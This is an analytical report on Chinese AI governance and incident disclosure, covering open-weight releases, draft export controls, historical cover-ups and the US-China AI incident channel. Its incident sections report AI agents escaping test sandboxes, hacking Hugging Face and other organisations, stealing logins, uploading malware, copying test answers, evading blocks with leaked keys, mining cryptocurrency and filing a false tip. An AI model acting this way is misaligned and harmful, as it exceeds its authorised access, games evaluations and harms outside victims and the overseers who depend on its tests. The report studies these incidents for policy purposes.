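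Chinese companies have their own reasons to release open-weight models. A little-known developer gets publicity from a free model, and foreign customers who distrust a Chinese company can run its model without sending the company any data. A company short of chips also gains when users supply the computing power. ChinaTalk argues that openness has won Chinese companies trust and worldwide use but reduced their revenue. The lost revenue matters because training is expensive. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million. The paper offers five possible explanations for why companies release these models anyway and says that several may apply at once.

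Companies have also made different choices about releasing their models. ByteDance publishes only some of its models. Technical staff at Moonshot told The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. This disagreement suggests that the state had not already made the decision for them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes a varied group of developers rather than a single national programme.

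Meta, a private American company, published the weights of its Llama models while trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a developer that is behind has good reasons to publish its weights under either system. Commercial position better explains why Chinese companies began to publish theirs than state policy does, though state policy helps explain why nobody stopped them.

The commercial explanation also implies that companies will become less open as they catch up and can charge more. The House committee itself says the Chinese companies have begun to make money from their models, as an ordinary business would want to after attracting users.

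### Tighter releases and export controls

Some Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and Moonshot's limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks in October addressed the danger that a powerful model could spread before anyone understood it. A staged release gives testers and defenders time while the developer can still change its plans. For open weights, limiting what the model itself can do is more useful than a filter on the developer's website because it is harder to remove.

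The release of Kimi K3 shows that a short delay before publishing a model's weights may achieve little. Moonshot offered K3 as an online service on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI reported after preliminary testing that K3's safeguards allowed offensive cyber work, but their findings had no visible effect on the release.

Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that the Chinese government will treat more capable models more strictly. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, as surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to have open weights.

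The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are the most concrete step. They would require a licence to export a model's weights, or private know-how such as its source code and training methods, if the model passed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk examined how many Chinese models each threshold would cover.

| Threshold | Chinese models covered in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ calculations used in training | None; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
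| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking to use |

The Straits Times describes the rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

These thresholds are poorly suited to preventing misuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for cyberattacks in June, yet no Z.ai model reaches the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. A developer could also stay under the limit by making its next model slightly smaller. And a model could need a licence for ranking among the ten safest in the world, which makes sense for protecting valuable technology but not for containing dangerous models.

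Another part of the draft fits the ministry's safety argument better. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an API, which lets the developer monitor and ban users.

The draft is unlikely to end open releases, as Concordia AI also concluded, because it exempts published technology and offers open-source projects automatic licences. Automatic licensing leaves officials no time to check whether a new model is dangerous. The exemption may even increase the risk for a while. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, and rushing leaves them less time to test models they can never take back.

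## How failures come to light and are corrected

Drexel and Kelley's forecast of a Chinese AI disaster depends on the claim that China hides its accidents. AI hasn't yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl in either country, so most of the evidence for this claim comes from other technologies.

### Chernobyl, SARS and Wenzhou

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials began evacuating the nearest town about 36 hours later, but they told the public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

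The failure to share information before the Chernobyl explosion did more damage than the silence afterward. Tests at a plant in Lithuania had shown in 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Specialists knew about the fault, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger when they pressed the shutdown button.

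SARS first appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003, and officials in Beijing kept understating the number of cases. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

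China then built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national health officials. In the first weeks of COVID-19, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials instead of using it as intended. The government had fixed the technical problem, but the incentive to keep quiet remained.

The rail collision near Wenzhou is a more mixed case. On 23 July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another, killing 40 people. Workers buried part of a wrecked carriage at the site, and propaganda officials told newspapers to limit their coverage. But Chinese people posted millions of angry messages online, and some newspapers ignored their instructions. That December, government investigators published a report that blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management, and held 54 officials responsible. By then the government had slowed the trains and suspended approval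 of new lines. It later abolished the railway ministry.

Public anger led to a serious correction in a one-party state. This might be harder to repeat today because the government has since tightened its control of social media.

### Death ceilings

Well-known disasters are a biased sample because they exclude any that were successfully covered up. Ordinary accidents provide a better test. In 2004 China's central government began setting each province an annual ceiling for accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for different types of accident. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion.

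*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the accidental deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. In every category of accident, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling. If officials had reported honestly, luck would have put about as many provinces slightly over the ceiling as slightly under it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 provincial reports fall within 2% of the ceiling. If officials reported honestly, about 20 might fall on each side. If 35 are below and 5 above, officials have probably adjusted about 15 of them.

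Some officials were very likely manipulating the figures, because they can't control fatal accidents precisely enough to stop just below a ceiling so often. Real safety work could produce some of this pattern, since a province close to its ceiling in December might shut its most dangerous mines until the new year.

The ceilings may also have saved lives. China's official count of accidental deaths fell from about 127,000 in 2005 to about 72,000 in 2012. The decline was larger in provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety. Small adjustments near the ceiling could not account for a fall of more than 40%, though unreported deaths might make the decline look larger than it was.

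Fisman and Wang's earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. In years without a fatal accident, the connected companies had fewer reports of major safety violations, which suggests their connections protected them from inspectors. The difference in death rates was smaller where officials' promotions depended on safety. Targets can therefore make officials enforce the rules more strictly, but can also give them a reason to falsify the results.

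If Beijing began to judge local officials by the number of serious AI incidents in their cities, it should expect them to hide some. An American company has a similar incentive to hide incidents if its share price falls every time it admits that a model escaped.

### Safe airlines and a faulty aircraft

China's airlines are the best evidence that technology can be safe under one-party rule. After several crashes in the 1990s, the aviation regulator became very strict. Between August 2010 and March 2022, the country's airlines flew more than 100 million hours without a fatal crash.

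A strict regulator can prevent accidents without being open about the ones that happen. Aviation accidents are difficult to conceal, because nobody can hide the loss of an airliner for long and international rules give the country that built the aircraft a part in the investigation. Yet three years after a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, China's aviation regulator had still not published a final report.

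Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a market can fail. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, so it left the software out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration had handed much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

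After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the plane. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. Congressional investigators, journalists and courts later exposed Boeing's internal messages in great detail. Their work helped correct the design and the certification rules, but only after both crashes.

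These cases can show how people come to hide a fault, but not how often that will happen with AI. A crash leaves wreckage, while an AI agent that breaks out of a test may leave only logs, which belong to its developer. But an agent that reaches the internet may leave traces on other people's computers in several countries. Aviation regulators have also had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI regulators have had only a few years to learn.

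### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got out of tests or went beyond the tasks they were given. The table shows four cases whose timing is fairly clear.

| Incident | When | Who brought it to light | Delay before the public knew | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 3 days after it ended | OpenAI paused some training and widened its investigation |
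| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest case | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some training |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment | By 7 August | Frontier Security, an American firm | Probably three weeks at most | Moonshot did not immediately comment |
| Agents run by Tencent tried to get round limits on a map service | 28 September–8 October | Swarmchasers, a research group | 6 days after the first recorded attempt | Tencent promised tighter network controls and monitoring |

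OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) states that on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. By then the victim had known about the intrusion for at least four days. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

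Anthropic was slower to tell the public, but it disclosed the breaches itself. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributes many of the summer's incidents to avoidable human mistakes. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator left three models connected to the internet during security tests. The models stole login details and uploaded malicious software to places where programmers share code.

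Headlines in Insurance Journal (2026) report that OpenAI's wider investigation found signs that other agents had also escaped, and that a model from Meta hacked an outside company. *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted its agents hacked an Australian government data portal. An Anthropic agent also submitted a false tip about a murder.

Outside testing doesn't always reduce the danger. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

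The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because the table includes only incidents that became public and omits those that companies are still keeping secret.

### Who tested Kimi K3

Accounts of the Kimi K3 incident disagree about who ran the test. Avcioglu (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* that UK AISI operated the test environment. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) placed the tests in Britain.

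Insurance Journal, which carries statements from both sides, shows that Frontier Security ran the test by itself using UK AISI's free software. UK AISI said it had not been involved, blamed the way the company had set up the software, and complained that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims.

The escape took little skill because Frontier had accidentally left an internet connection open, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). K3 used the connection to copy the answers to its test from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and did not attack anyone.

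Frontier argued that the incident was still worrying because K3 was already public. The American models involved in the summer's attacks were either unreleased or had safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. This is a good argument about misuse, since anyone can download K3, but the incident is much weaker evidence of loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face.

### Tencent's map-reading agents

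The clearest Chinese incident was minor. Agents on Tencent's cloud servers were looking up the entrances of parks, museums and zoos on Amap, Alibaba's map service. When Amap blocked their automated requests, some tried workarounds, such as passing requests through other websites or using access keys that programmers had left in public code. According to *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* in The Indian Express, most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, and the agents did not breach Amap's main defences.

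Swarmchasers published a first account on 4 October, while the activity was still happening. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* describes how the researchers then hid text on a web page, inviting the agents to send them questions. The agents began doing so on 7 October. One said it was checking map information, declined to reveal details of its system for security reasons, and later thanked the researchers for their help.

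Tencent responded on 16 October, two days after the group's fuller report. The company said the agents were part of its evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Its own Hunyuan models were not involved.

According to the Indian Express, this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue behaviour by agents. That is true of public statements about an incident, but Chinese developers had already described such behaviour in research. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from Alibaba, reported that during training an agent called ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity. Specialists could learn from the long technical paper, but it was hardly a public warning.

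No Chinese regulator has publicly announced a comparable incident, and TC260's September framework gave no dates for the ones it described.

### Why so few Chinese incidents are known

The short list of Chinese incidents could mean that Chinese AI fails less often, that it is too weak to fail spectacularly, that its developers test it less, or that they don't disclose failures.

Better behaviour is the least likely explanation. Controlled experiments have found similar deception and rule-breaking in agents built on Chinese and American models.

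The weakness of Chinese models probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's agents escaped by finding a previously unknown software flaw, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models at exploiting flaws. According to The Korea Times, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. But agents don't need to exploit a flaw when somebody leaves a connection open, as happened with K3. Kyle Chan told AFP that Chinese models were already capable enough to "cause some real trouble".

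Less testing may matter as much, because several of the American incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and a developer that runs few of these tests has fewer chances to see its models escape. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) contrasts recent Chinese safety work with an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, only 3.6% of which (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. That figure doesn't count unpublished tests. If developers didn't run the tests, customers may be the first to discover the failures.

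Chan also thinks Chinese developers disclose less because they already struggle to win trust abroad and are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said DeepSeek was putting much more effort into safety than before but did not announce it.

These explanations are hard to separate because the number of known incidents depends on all of them. Suppose two countries each have 20 incidents. In the first, developers notice 60% of them and disclose three-quarters of those, so the public hears of nine. In the second, developers notice 30% and disclose a third of those, so the public hears of two. Judged by public reports, the second country would look more than four times as safe as the first.

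Incidents that outsiders discover could help estimate how often developers disclose failures. If independent researchers found ten incidents and developers had already reported three of them, the disclosure rate would be about 30%. There are far too few such cases to make an estimate for Chinese developers. The available evidence is consistent with Chinese developers reporting fewer of the largest escapes because their models are weaker and tested less, and fewer small ones because they disclose less.

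### Regulators, reporters and outside testers

Under its formal rules, China's government might learn of an incident sooner than American authorities would. Since November 2025, the CAC has required network operators to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. California and New York laws give AI developers days to report incidents.

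TC260 also published a guide to AI emergencies in September 2025. AI Safety in China explains that the guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity, from general to "especially major", based on the importance of the affected services, the business losses and the harm to society. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, suspend a service if necessary and notify regulators of significant incidents.

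The guide covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks on AI systems. It does not mention loss of control, and it is mainly for companies that provide AI services. If an AI agent escaped during a developer's internal test, the incident might therefore not fit any of the guide's categories unless the agent damaged somebody's network. Deadlines also do little if people fear the consequences of reporting, as the death ceilings showed.

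A report that reaches only the government doesn't warn other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed breaches within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, and each announcement may have prompted the other companies to check their own logs.

American journalists and courts can expose information that a company wants to hide, though often long after the harm. Employees can speak up earlier. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 and publicly warned about the danger of AI that improves itself. In China, Jiang Yanyong's warning about SARS probably saved lives, but the authorities detained him the following year. Legal protection for employees who speak up doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen, though. Months before the first 737 MAX crash, a Boeing manager who was worried about conditions in the factory urged the company to halt production, but Boeing kept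 building the plane.

Outside testing is the most promising way to expose failures in China because it doesn't require a free press or a sympathetic court. The Straits Times reports that under Chinese standards, developers may commission independent assessments and outside researchers are expected to test open models. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, but Beijing has not. Outsiders can therefore test a released Chinese model fairly easily, but they have little chance of seeing an accident during its training.

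Chinese open models have also helped people investigate American failures. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful.

### The US-China incident channel

An AI accident in one country could be more dangerous if it affected the other. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

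When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about such incidents. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), they also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", and promises another exchange by November. The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, what counts as an incident, or what information each government would share.

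Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. At the summit, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI and said both countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure it, according to the Hindustan Times article of the same title. Trump said he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was and claimed that China agreed.

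A hotline works only if the other side answers and the caller knows what has happened. According to The Korea Times, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, so Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing before then.

Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect Washington to report every accident truthfully, but also to claim an accident after 60% of attacks. Washington's message should then raise their estimate that the intrusion was an accident only from 50% to about 63%. If Washington also sent technical records that it could fake in only 10% of attacks, the estimate would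 rise to about 91%. This is why the two governments need to decide in advance what evidence they will exchange.

### What Shenzhen added

The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. AFP had reported beforehand that officials would work out the details of the channel there. According to Thorbecke, the official Chinese summary had one line on AI, which called for closer coordination, the prevention of security risks and human control. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also told the summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

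The most specific result concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This appears to go further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

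But Bessent was describing an understanding between leaders, and he did not define a major operation or say how much a person must do. Neither country can easily check the other's command systems, so the promise is mainly useful as a standard that military planners could turn into detailed rules.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* nevertheless describes a warm meeting afterwards and a Chinese promise of greater cooperation on AI.

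None of these statements announced that the incident channel had opened. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have been discussing a dialogue in which each government could notify the other of AI threats. The two governments will also have to decide who receives these notifications, since several Chinese bodies share responsibility for AI and no American agency clearly leads.

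Qian told AFP that binding agreements on specific standards would be hard to reach soon. She expected more from meetings between technical researchers, who can compare their evaluations directly. These researchers could resolve a dispute like the one over Kimi K3, because Frontier Security and UK AISI disagreed about the setup of a piece of free software.
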